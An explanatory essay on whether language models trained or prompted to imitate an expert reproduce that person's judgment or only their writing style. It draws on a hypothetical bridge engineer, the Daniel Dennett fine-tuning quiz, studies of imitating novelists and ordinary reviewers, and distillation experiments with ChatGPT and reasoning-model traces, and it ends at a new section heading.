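# Does imitating an expert's text reproduce their judgment or only their voice?

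## What it would mean to copy an expert's judgment

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers can train or instruct one to write like a particular person, and researchers have tried this with philosophers, scientists, judges and ordinary survey respondents. The results often read convincingly, but that doesn't show that the model decides as the person would, or decides well. This matters to anyone who wants to use the copy in the person's place. Some proposals for making AI safe also depend on copying a person's judgment, including HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of perfect imitations of that person, who have the same help.

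Suppose a bridge engineer has published 150 short opinions over twenty years on whether a damaged road bridge may stay open to traffic. A county now asks her about a steel bridge with a long crack in its main girder. Inspectors have measured the crack three times in ten years, and it has not grown. Many of her opinions concern bridges with long cracks, but all of those cracks were growing, and she closed every one of those bridges.

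Her *voice* is everything in a text that marks her as its writer, including her wording, tone, structure, favourite themes and stock positions, such as her well-known distrust of fresh paint over rust. Her *judgment* is how she decides a case that her existing writing does not settle, such as the county's bridge. *Fidelity* is how closely a copy's decisions match those she would make, whether hers are right or wrong. *Quality* is how good the decisions are by a standard that does not depend on her. For a bridge, somebody could in principle check the decision by cutting out the girder and loading it until it breaks.

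A copy can have an expert's voice, match her verdict, or be correct without doing the other two. Suppose an expert would keep a bridge open and its girder is sound. A model might write two hundred words that her colleagues would take for hers, but recommend closing the bridge. A spreadsheet that returns only the word "open" matches her verdict and is correct, but it has no voice. If the girder is in fact weak, a copy that matches her verdict is faithful but wrong, and it would have to depart from her verdict to be right.

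*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out office work, separates fidelity from quality in much the same way. It describes two analysts who draw different forecasts from the same report because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may meet professional standards, but only one is the forecast of the analyst the system is supposed to represent, so a system can be competent without being faithful to that analyst. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for models that simulate individuals, draws the other distinction, between a person's "mindset" and their linguistic expression, meaning vocabulary, tone and syntax. Judgment as defined here is narrower than mindset, because a model can reproduce much of a person's mindset by repeating opinions they have already published.

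### How an imitation is made

Most imitations start from a base model, which is trained on a very large body of text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

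Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here the engineer's 150 opinions. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and adds material to its input. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a certain person or kind of person, and the user can paste samples of her writing below it. Retrieval automates the choice of samples. A search program finds the passages in her published work that are most similar to the new question and adds them to the prompt. For the county's bridge, it would presumably find her opinions on long cracks, all of which end in closure.

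In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether several such methods could predict how much two strangers liked each other. They built digital twins of 710 people who had held recorded video calls with strangers. A digital twin is a model given detailed data about one real person in order to predict that person's answers. Each twin's prompt contained some personal details, personality scores and three excerpts of about 400 words from the person's other calls. The twins of two people who had met then held a simulated first conversation, and each rated how much it liked the other. With prompting alone, their ratings had a correlation of 0.277 with the real pair's ratings. The researchers then tried to make the twins talk more like the real people by fine-tuning on those people's speech and adding a person-specific adjustment to the model's internal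 activity. Together, these changes did not improve the correlation in the planned test, and they lowered it by 0.183 in an exploratory second round.

That result is weaker evidence against voice than it looks, because fine-tuning made the twins worse at conversation without clearly making them more like the people they imitated. The twins repeated whole sentences in about 70% of their conversations, which the real speakers never did, and a person's own adjustment predicted their speech no better than no adjustment.

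After reading the real calls, twins gave partners between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 7, while people gave 6.0. Adding one sentence with the owner's average past rating raised the twins' ratings to 5.71, but they then relied on that number. When Ye and colleagues supplied another person's average instead, the correlation with the owner's ratings dropped to 0.005. A small statistical model did better. The researchers fitted it to 574 other real conversations to learn how to combine a twin's answers with its owner's past ratings. It beat their best baseline without a twin by 0.059 in correlation, a margin only just distinguishable from zero. Records of people's past decisions were therefore of some use once a model had learned how to weigh them.

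### What training on text rewards

Ordinary training scores a model by its loss, summed over the words of a text. The loss for each word is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose a 200-word opinion states its verdict in one word, "open" or "closed". The figures that follow are illustrative.

Before fine-tuning, the model assigns the right verdict a probability of 50%, a loss of 1 bit. Afterwards it assigns 90%, a loss of 0.15 bits. The model has also learned the engineer's phrasing, which lowers the loss on each of the other words by only 0.05 bits, equivalent to raising a word's probability from 20% to 20.7%.

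| What the model has learned | Words affected | Saving per word | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 1 | 0.85 bits | 0.85 bits |
| The phrasing | 199 | 0.05 bits | 9.95 bits |

Learning the phrasing would reduce the loss almost twelve times as much as learning the verdict, since even complete certainty about the verdict would save only 1 bit. A model could learn both, but one that learned only the phrasing would show a large fall in its loss and still do no better than chance on the verdict about the bridge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training models with human ratings, makes the general criticism that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice of a different synonym.

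Real training sets can be just as lopsided. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) found that citations carried 81% of the training weight in a set of housing law questions and answers, while the answers carried 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning of a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, raised its success at picking the right citation out of ten from 58% to 99%. Its score for telling the two possible answers apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, rose only from 0.56 to 0.65. Giving answers, citations and connecting prose equal weight raised that score to 0.76 and barely reduced citation accuracy. But on questions held out of training, equal weighting scored 0.60 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.58, so the gain was mostly limited to questions the model had trained on.

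Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, looked for the decisive words directly. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems, swapped a word for other likely ones, and let the model finish each altered solution. If every swap led to a wrong answer, they counted the word as critical. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.2% on eleven mathematics tests when trained only on the critical words, which were under 12% of the total, compared with 52.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. For a Llama model, the advantage was half a percentage point. The method needs answers that a program can check, which most of the engineer's opinions don't have.

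### What perfect prediction would require

The arithmetic above describes a model partway through its training, and there is a serious argument that the conclusion changes if training goes far enough. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which disputes the belief that a model trained on human text can never be more capable than the humans who wrote it. He points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who types the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes, only has to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it. Similarly, people make mistakes without having to foresee them, but a model has to represent a person well enough to predict which mistakes they will make.

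By the same reasoning, a model that gave high probability to every next word of any opinion the engineer might write, including the verdict, would have to contain something that does the same job as her judgment. It would have to take in the crack, the steel and the traffic and reach the conclusion she would reach. It would arguably need more than she has, because it must also infer from the page who is writing and what she has left out. On this view, a model learning to predict her writing picks up her voice before her judgment.

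Gwern Branwen made the link to the bits in his 2020 essay *Scaling hypothesis*. Early in training, a model makes large, easy gains from spelling, common words and phrasing. As those run out, the remaining errors are rare, and fixing each one improves the model's score very little. A model that guesses at random whether Janelle, who ate some ice cream, is "he" or "she" does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than a model that always gets it right, though any reader would notice the mistake. Confusing whether a character is alive or dead makes a far smaller difference still. Yet the model can now improve only by fixing such errors, which requires keeping track of people, causes and reasons. In the example of the opinion, the 9.95 bits of phrasing eventually run out, and only the verdict is left to learn.

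Several commenters on LessWrong accepted the logic of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* but doubted its relevance. One saw no reason to think that a model of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, would ever predict that well. Another objected that what a loss function ideally calls for "in principle tells you very little about what the system will do". Branwen had raised similar doubts, including that a model might keep improving only at the surface features of text, and concluded that larger models had overcome these problems in practice. Later models have borne this out for general ability. The training task also doesn't show by itself what a model lacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* observes that people too are, at one level of description, predictors of their next sensation.

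A model that could predict every opinion the engineer might write would copy her judgment perfectly by definition, since those opinions include her verdict on the county's bridge. But training measures loss only on texts that exist, and a model could predict those perfectly by memorising them and still get the bridge wrong. A base model can learn how the world works from an enormous quantity of general text, but from this engineer it has only 30,000 words and 150 yes-or-no verdicts. The verdicts carry at most 150 bits of information about how she decides.

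Copying an expert's judgment perfectly would not guarantee good answers. A model that can predict her mistakes will make them when asked to write as her, and may do so even if it could have answered correctly under another instruction.

### Why finite text leaves judgment open

Two simple rules fit everything the engineer has published. The first is to close a bridge when the crack in its main girder is longer than ten centimetres, and the second is to close it when the crack has grown since the last inspection. In her 150 cases, the long cracks were always growing and the short ones never were, so both rules lead to the same verdict every time and a model that has learned either one has the same loss on her verdicts. The crack in the county's bridge is longer than ten centimetres but has not grown since the last inspection, so the bridge would be closed under the first rule but stay open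 under the second.

Adding more opinions helps only to a limited extent. If ten yes-or-no features of a bridge matter, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Her opinions cover at most 150 of them, so some rule has to fill in the remaining 874 or more. In a fine-tuned model, that rule comes largely from the base model, which learned it from what other people have written about bridges. The copy may then express a typical engineer's decisions in her voice. Those decisions could even be better than hers, but they would not reproduce her judgment.

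Her written reasons help rule out some explanations of her decisions. If she regularly writes that she closed a bridge because the crack was growing, the length rule becomes much less plausible. But experts do not write down everything they go by. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes the philosopher's well-known remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi meant the hunches and informed guesses that guide an investigation but are never put into words. The engineer may go by the colour of the rust at the tip of the crack, or the sound of the deck under a lorry, and mention neither.

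The expert's tacit knowledge still shapes her verdicts, so a model might learn it from enough of them, paired with the photographs and measurements she had in front of her, even if no one puts it into words. Her prose alone is a poor source for that knowledge because it omits much of what she was responding to.

Researchers can observe only the products of a scientist's thinking, such as published papers, which colleagues, revisions and the conventions of the field have already reshaped. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this problem by testing models on a topic where a scientist's old phrases and favourite methods are less useful. They gave models each scientist's papers on earlier topics, through retrieval, prompting or training, and then asked how that scientist would approach their most recent topic,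 which none of those papers covered.

### Three tests

The simplest test of an imitation is whether readers can tell it from the person's own writing. Experimenters show people a genuine text next to the model's and count how often they pick the genuine one, as they did with a model trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This measures voice. Readers who know the engineer's work would notice an uncharacteristic phrase or a position she has attacked in print, but they can't know what she would say about the stationary crack, so they could easily miss a wrong verdict written in her style.

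To test whether a copy reproduces an expert's judgment, both have to decide the same cases from comparable information, and those cases must have been kept out of the copy's data. Raw agreement can mislead, because if the expert keeps 80% of bridges open, a program that always answers "open" will agree with her 80% of the time. A useful control is to build the copy from somebody else's data and see whether agreement falls, as Ye and colleagues did when they swapped the rating histories. Xu and colleagues suggest another control, a capable assistant that merely knows the person's preferences. No copy can be expected to match the expert more reliably than she would match herself on a second reading of the same file.

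Testing whether the copy is right requires a check independent of the expert, such as a load test, a game result, or a verified proof. The natural comparison is with the same model when it isn't imitating the expert, because a strong model may decide well regardless of whose name is in the prompt. In fields without agreed answers, such as philosophy, researchers can compare a model's answers with the philosopher's and show them to readers, but they can't mark them right or wrong.

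## A model trained on Daniel Dennett's books

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who wrote for decades about consciousness, free will and the minds of machines. In the early 2020s, with his permission, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser and their collaborators fine-tuned a language model on his work. They had already practised on Immanuel Kant's writing and on posts from Schwitzgebel's blog. Dennett was alive to answer questions himself, so they could compare the model's answers with his.

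*How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes how the team trained GPT-3 on Dennett's writing. GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was advanced for its time but is far behind current models. The team trained the final version on 15 books and 269 articles. They removed headers, footnotes and reference lists, then cut the remaining text into passages of up to about 750 words. They did not pair the passages with questions, so this trained the model to produce Dennett's prose but not to answer questions. Dennett often sets out other philosophers' positions before attacking them, so the team expected that the model might attribute some of those positions to him.

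### The quiz

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) asked Dennett ten questions, including whether human beings have free will, whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain, and what he valued in the work of the philosopher David Chalmers. They then asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each.

The researchers rejected the model's answers only on mechanical grounds, such as being too short or containing a giveaway like the word "Interviewer", and not for quality. They trimmed the rest to roughly the length of Dennett's reply, cutting at the end of a sentence. Participants saw all five answers to a question and had to find Dennett's.

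The 425 participants fell into three groups. Dennett or Strasser contacted the experts on Dennett's work, the second group followed a link on Schwitzgebel's blog, and the third came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The Prolific group took a shorter quiz and had to pick out the answer of "an actual human philosopher".

| Group | People | Questions | Average correct | Share correct |
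|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 10 | 5.1 | 51% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 10 | 4.8 | 48% |
| Prolific participants | 98 | 5 | 1.2 | 24% |
| Guessing at random | – | – | – | 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80% right. No expert identified all ten of Dennett's answers, and only one identified nine. On two questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than they chose Dennett's.

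Even so, the experts could tell a difference. If the five answers had been equally convincing, the experts would have chosen each about 20% of the time. They chose Dennett's 51% of the time, about four times as often as the average machine answer (about 12%). The model also had four attempts at every question, and one good attempt was enough to mislead someone.

### The question about robots

The question that experts found hardest was whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs and desires. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* printed two of the answers. Dennett answered that we have already built "digital boxes of truths", but that they have no beliefs because they cannot act on those truths. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. The model's answer was that some existing robots already qualify. Its example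 was the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose group at MIT was building machines with some real competence in simple environments.

An expert would have had good reasons to choose the model's answer. Dennett's best-known position is that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a believer, and he was willing to apply this even to a chess computer. He had also worked with Brooks's group in the 1990s. His own reply is short and jokey, and it seems less generous to machines than his books. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in his 2025 post *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that on one of the ten questions the model arguably expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett did. That description fits the robot question well.

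At face value, the model's answer is yes and Dennett's is no, although the two can be reconciled because Brooks's robots act on the world and the boxes of truths do not. The quiz still credited the model whenever an expert chose its answer. That answer had Dennett's voice and took a position he had often defended in print, but it was not what he decided when asked.

The quiz also didn't measure whether an answer was sound. An expert could think the argument about Brooks's robots was poor and still choose it, if it seemed like the kind of poor argument Dennett would make. No one checked whether the model would take the same side as Dennett in a dispute that was new to him, the kind of check that Gu and colleagues later ran for 217 scientists. Dennett had been writing about free will and machine minds for decades, so his books already contained most of what the model needed.

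A single answer also can't show whether there is a stable view behind it. Strasser and colleagues gave the model the same prompt four times, asking what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, meaning the felt quality of experience. Two answers were roughly yes and two were no or probably no. Dennett thought the term misleading and denied that even people have phenomenal consciousness in some common senses. He could therefore have accepted that an AI might in principle be conscious while objecting to the term, but none of the four answers did this.

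Some of that variation came from the random choice of words. In pilot tests, Strasser and colleagues reduced the randomness. The answers became more alike but also blander, and more of them began "There is no easy answer to this question".

### What the researchers thought they had shown

Schwitzgebel and his co-authors claimed only that a language model could produce short philosophical texts that even experts had trouble telling from the philosopher's own. "We didn't create another Daniel Dennett", Schwitzgebel told Vice. He also denied that the quiz was a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden respondent and tries to work out whether it is human. He said a good Turing test would need a long conversation with somebody who knew how chatbots fail. Strasser wanted the experiment to teach people that such programs are unreliable, since some of their output will be false and users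 do not know which parts.

Dennett gave the most direct, though informal, evidence about fidelity. He thought most of the machine answers were "pretty good" and said he would "sign on to" a few of the best without further discussion. A few others were nonsense or got his views completely wrong. His comments come closer to a test of judgment than the experts' guesses do, because he was assessing what the answers claimed. But he was reading finished answers, and agreeing with a well-phrased position is easier than arriving at it independently.

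Before the quiz, Strasser and colleagues had warned that a model might seem, even to experts, to represent Dennett's views without doing so. They pointed out that what experts think an author would say can differ from what the author does say, as later happened with the robot question. They called a replica that could reliably give the answers a philosopher might have given "a distant dream".

### Imitating novelists

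Language models have since become much better at imitating a writer's voice, at least when trained on a large body of that writer's work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three AI models with 28 writers, nearly all of them graduates or students of master's programmes in creative writing. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style and the one they thought better written.

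In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including twenty samples of the author's work. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The results below are odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that readers favoured the AI text and a figure below 1 that they favoured the human one.

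| Readers | Judging | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | Style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| 28 trained writers | Quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| 516 general readers | Style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| 516 general readers | Quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Once the models were fine-tuned, the trained writers had an estimated 74% chance of choosing the AI excerpt for style and a 58% chance of choosing it for quality. Readers as a whole favoured the fine-tuned models' style for 29 of the 30 authors and their quality for 28. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words typically cost $81.

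This contest was easier than the Dennett quiz in one respect, because the model's writing was compared with other people's imitations of Atwood rather than with her own work. The researchers left out the authors' original passages because readers might have recognised them or found them online.

The instructions also determined most of what happened in each passage. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reproduces the instructions for an excerpt in the style of the novelist Ottessa Moshfegh. They specify that the narrator buys a television and video recorder on September 11, watches the footage of the attacks repeatedly, and admires the courage of a woman who jumps from the North Tower. The training examples had the same form. GPT-4o described the content of a passage from one of the author's books, and the model being fine-tuned learned to turn that description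 back into the passage.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that this still takes judgment, since a writer has to decide how to write each sentence and no prompt can specify all those choices. That is reasonable for fiction, because choosing the sentences is a large part of a novelist's work. But a description of the content of a philosopher's or engineer's text would include the conclusion, so the model would only have to write it up.

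### Imitating ordinary writers

Results are much weaker for people who are not famous and have supplied only a few samples. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five texts by one of 400 journalists, email writers, bloggers and forum users, along with a summary of what to write. They then checked whether a separate program, which they had trained to recognise the authors, included the right person in its five best guesses. It did so for 95.5% of genuine blog posts, 39% of GPT-4o's imitations of them, and 17% of the posts GPT-4o wrote from the summary alone.

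GPT-4o scored far higher on news articles, at 87%, but it scored 84% there without seeing any of the journalist's writing. The journalists covered different subjects, so the topic alone was usually enough to identify them. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference in any of the four genres.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was unusually consistent. Each model was given three of a person's reviews and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. Another program measured the distance between the new review and the old ones. Two genuine reviews by the same person averaged 0.20 apart, and reviews by different people 0.37. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if it came within about 0.26.

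Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Much of Gemini's lead came from copying. Under each of the two prompts, one of which explicitly forbade copying, its reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 repeated sentences when they compared the reviewers' own texts with each other. Gemini reused one reviewer's complaint about not having thought of a brand sooner and changed little except the product name.

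The tests date from December 2025 and January 2026, so current models may do better. They also used only prompting, which had produced the weaker results with novelists. As Gupta and Ishihara point out, a review that fails this measurement might still fool a person, because few people examine a message as closely as the program does.

Both studies of ordinary writers had the same problem. A program or a reader can recognise an author from the subject or from borrowed sentences as well as from style. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, try to separate style from content during training. They have a language model rewrite an author's passages as neutral statements that keep the events and claims but drop the style. They train on these statements to find the patterns in the model's internal activity that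 mostly carry content, then suppress those patterns while training on the original passages. The resulting imitations are closer to the author's style and copy less of the training text.

In this method, training suppresses an author's content, including the claims, and the user supplies new ones. It could help a model write up the engineer's opinion on the cracked bridge in her voice, once somebody else had decided whether to close it.

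## Small models trained on a stronger model's answers

When the expert is another language model, researchers can generate as much of its writing as they want and grade the imitator's answers against a key. In this method, called distillation, they fine-tune a weaker model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). Most of these experiments measure how many questions the student gets right. They rarely check whether the student gives the same wrong answers as the teacher.

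### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results nearly as good as ChatGPT's. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024) by building similar models. They first released the work in May 2023, and all the models in it are now far out of date.

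The researchers gathered public ChatGPT output, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT and 27,000 answers from a research collection. They trained three base models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of it. The smallest was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The other two were versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

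About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse, on benchmarks of exam questions, factual questions, programming and school mathematics. The larger LLaMA answered 20% of a set of factual questions correctly before imitation training and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT answered 31% correctly.

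The crowd workers had mostly been judging form. When asked how a machine-learning method called actor-critic improves on another called REINFORCE, ChatGPT and the student both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. Only a reader who knew the subject would notice that ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues had left programming questions out of the comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so using it as the judge didn't solve the problem.

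More training data made the students sound more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT used a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before this training, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. A second answer from ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time. But the crowd ratings soon stopped rising, and the benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Starting from a larger base model, by contrast, improved both. Gu and colleagues later saw fine-tuning have a similar effect with scientists, raising word overlap while other scores fell.

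Imitation worked much better when it was limited to a single task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples resembling the factual questions and trained the larger LLaMA on those alone. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, closing more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. The general collection was far bigger but contained few questions of that kind.

Their explanation was that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, which used roughly a thousand times as much text as the imitation training. Fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it already knows. They also warned that training a student to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess, because it learns to sound as certain as the teacher without having the teacher's grounds for certainty.

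### Training on reasoning traces

The conversations in that experiment mostly showed ChatGPT's finished answers. Later models write out a long reasoning trace before they answer, including false starts, checks and changes of approach. This gives a student model far more to imitate.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards attempts that reach the right answer. The company then used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

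*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these students and their base models under the same procedure. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 mostly easier problems.

| Test | 1.5B base | 1.5B student | 7B base | 7B student |
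|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51.7 | 84.9 | 64.3 | 94.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 52.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 39.0 |

AIME scores are noisy because one problem is worth more than three percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs, and the gains are much larger than the noise. The 2025 contest took place after DeepSeek had released the student models, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

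Part of the improvement on the easier test didn't depend on traces. The standard version of the 7B model, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, scored 82.9% on MATH-500 but only 10.7% on AIME 2025, so the traces helped mostly on hard problems.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 traces from R1. Its score on the AIME 2024 math exam rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, and its score on a programming benchmark rose less, from 48.9% to 57.0%.

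These results contradict the 2023 experiment less directly than they seem to. The new students started from much stronger base models and trained heavily on mathematics and code, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that a better base model and a narrower task both helped. The smallest DeepSeek student also had some of the weaknesses seen in 2023. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME 2024 (28.9% to 9.3%) but lost to it on graduate-level science questions (33.8% to 49.9%) and programming (16.9% to 32.9%). Still, the students had clearly gained more than a voice, since they could solve competition problems.

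### Teaching a method or drawing out an ability

Researchers disagree about what the students gained. The traces may teach the base model a new method of solving problems. Or the base model may have already learned the method from similar reasoning in its original training, and the traces may only make it use the method regularly. If the traces only draw out an existing ability, a handful should be enough, and their exact content shouldn't matter much. The student also shouldn't solve problems that its base model never solves, however many attempts the base model gets.

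A handful of a stronger model's answers can be enough to improve a model's reasoning. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, fine-tuned a 32B Qwen base model on 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. It then solved 17.1% of 256 competition problems, compared with 11.7% for a mathematics model more than twice its size that had no such training. Twenty examples can't contain much mathematics. The same procedure failed on 7B and 14B models, which suggests that the 32B model already had something the smaller ones lacked.

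Li and colleagues damaged 4,618 correct QwQ traces in different ways to find out which features of a trace matter. They trained a separate copy of the 32B model on each damaged set and averaged each copy's scores on four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| *Content changed* | |
| Different traces, all with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
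| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| *Structure changed* | |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Shuffling the steps removed most of the gain, even though every step was still present and about the right problem. Training on traces with wrong answers kept most of it. Li and colleagues concluded that structure matters and content hardly does, but their results support a weaker claim. Wrong answers reduced the 12.1-point gain by 3.2 points, about a quarter, and replacing every digit ruined the model's performance. Two of the four tests also have only 30 to 40 problems, so small differences in scores on them mean little.

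The same experiment showed that a student can pick up a reasoning model's voice without its ability. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps from the training answers, the student used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored slightly lower. When they shuffled the steps instead, more than 92% of a student's answers began with a phrase such as "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

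Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, repeated the comparison of right and wrong answers on a larger scale. They used a small Qwen model to generate 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, then trained separate students on the 22,222 correct solutions and the 25,778 incorrect ones. Across several base models, training only on incorrect solutions kept 94.7% of the improvement in mathematics. One arithmetic slip can spoil an answer when the rest of the solution may be sound, so this result doesn't mean that bad reasoning is as useful for training as good reasoning.

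Yu and colleagues also trained models only on problems the models could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for an 8B model and 643 for a 14B model. These models improved almost as much as those trained on 3,000 randomly chosen problems. Since they could already find the answers, they can't have gained much from seeing them, so they must have learned something about how to work through problems.

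### Evidence that large sets of traces teach something new

All of these scores count success on a single attempt. A student could raise its score by more reliably solving problems that its base model solves only occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measured how many problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

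In one experiment, researchers removed every training problem that a 1.5B Qwen model failed to solve in 256 attempts, then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's correct solutions to the rest. Its single-attempt score on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model overtook it when both were given enough attempts. Fine-tuning had made the model more reliable on moderately difficult problems but worse on some of the hardest. It never solved seven of the 18 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts.

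By contrast, DeepSeek's student, built on the same base model, solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems when given 256 attempts at each. The base model solved 56.7%, and no more with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings in new knowledge. This comparison alone can't establish that, because DeepSeek trained its student on at least 26 times as many samples and used a different teacher, either of which might explain the result. The difference on AIME is also just four problems, though a similar gap appeared on the hardest problems in MATH-500.

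Other comparisons also suggest that training on large sets of traces adds to a student's ability. DeepSeek-AI gave a 32B base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning so it could discover good methods through its own attempts. It reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while a student of the same size trained to imitate R1 reached 72.6%. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a study of how to choose traces for training, argues that a teacher's traces can add basic reasoning moves that reinforcement learning can then build on.

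*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares models trained on about 1,000 traces with DeepSeek's student models. At 32B parameters, the two scored almost the same on graduate-level science questions, 60.1% and 59.6%. On AIME, the model trained on 1,000 traces scored 36.7% and DeepSeek's scored 83.3%. At 1.5B, the gap was large even on easier mathematics problems, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.8% and the other 42.6%, but DeepSeek's had started from a model specialised in mathematics.

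Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. Training on a few dozen to a few thousand traces mainly makes a capable base model more reliable at what it can already do some of the time. Training on hundreds of thousands appears to extend what the model can do, particularly if it is small or the problems are hard. Nobody has yet varied the number of traces, the teacher and the new knowledge one at a time, so it isn't clear how much of that extension comes from learning a method and how much from learning more mathematics.

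### Whether the student works like its teacher

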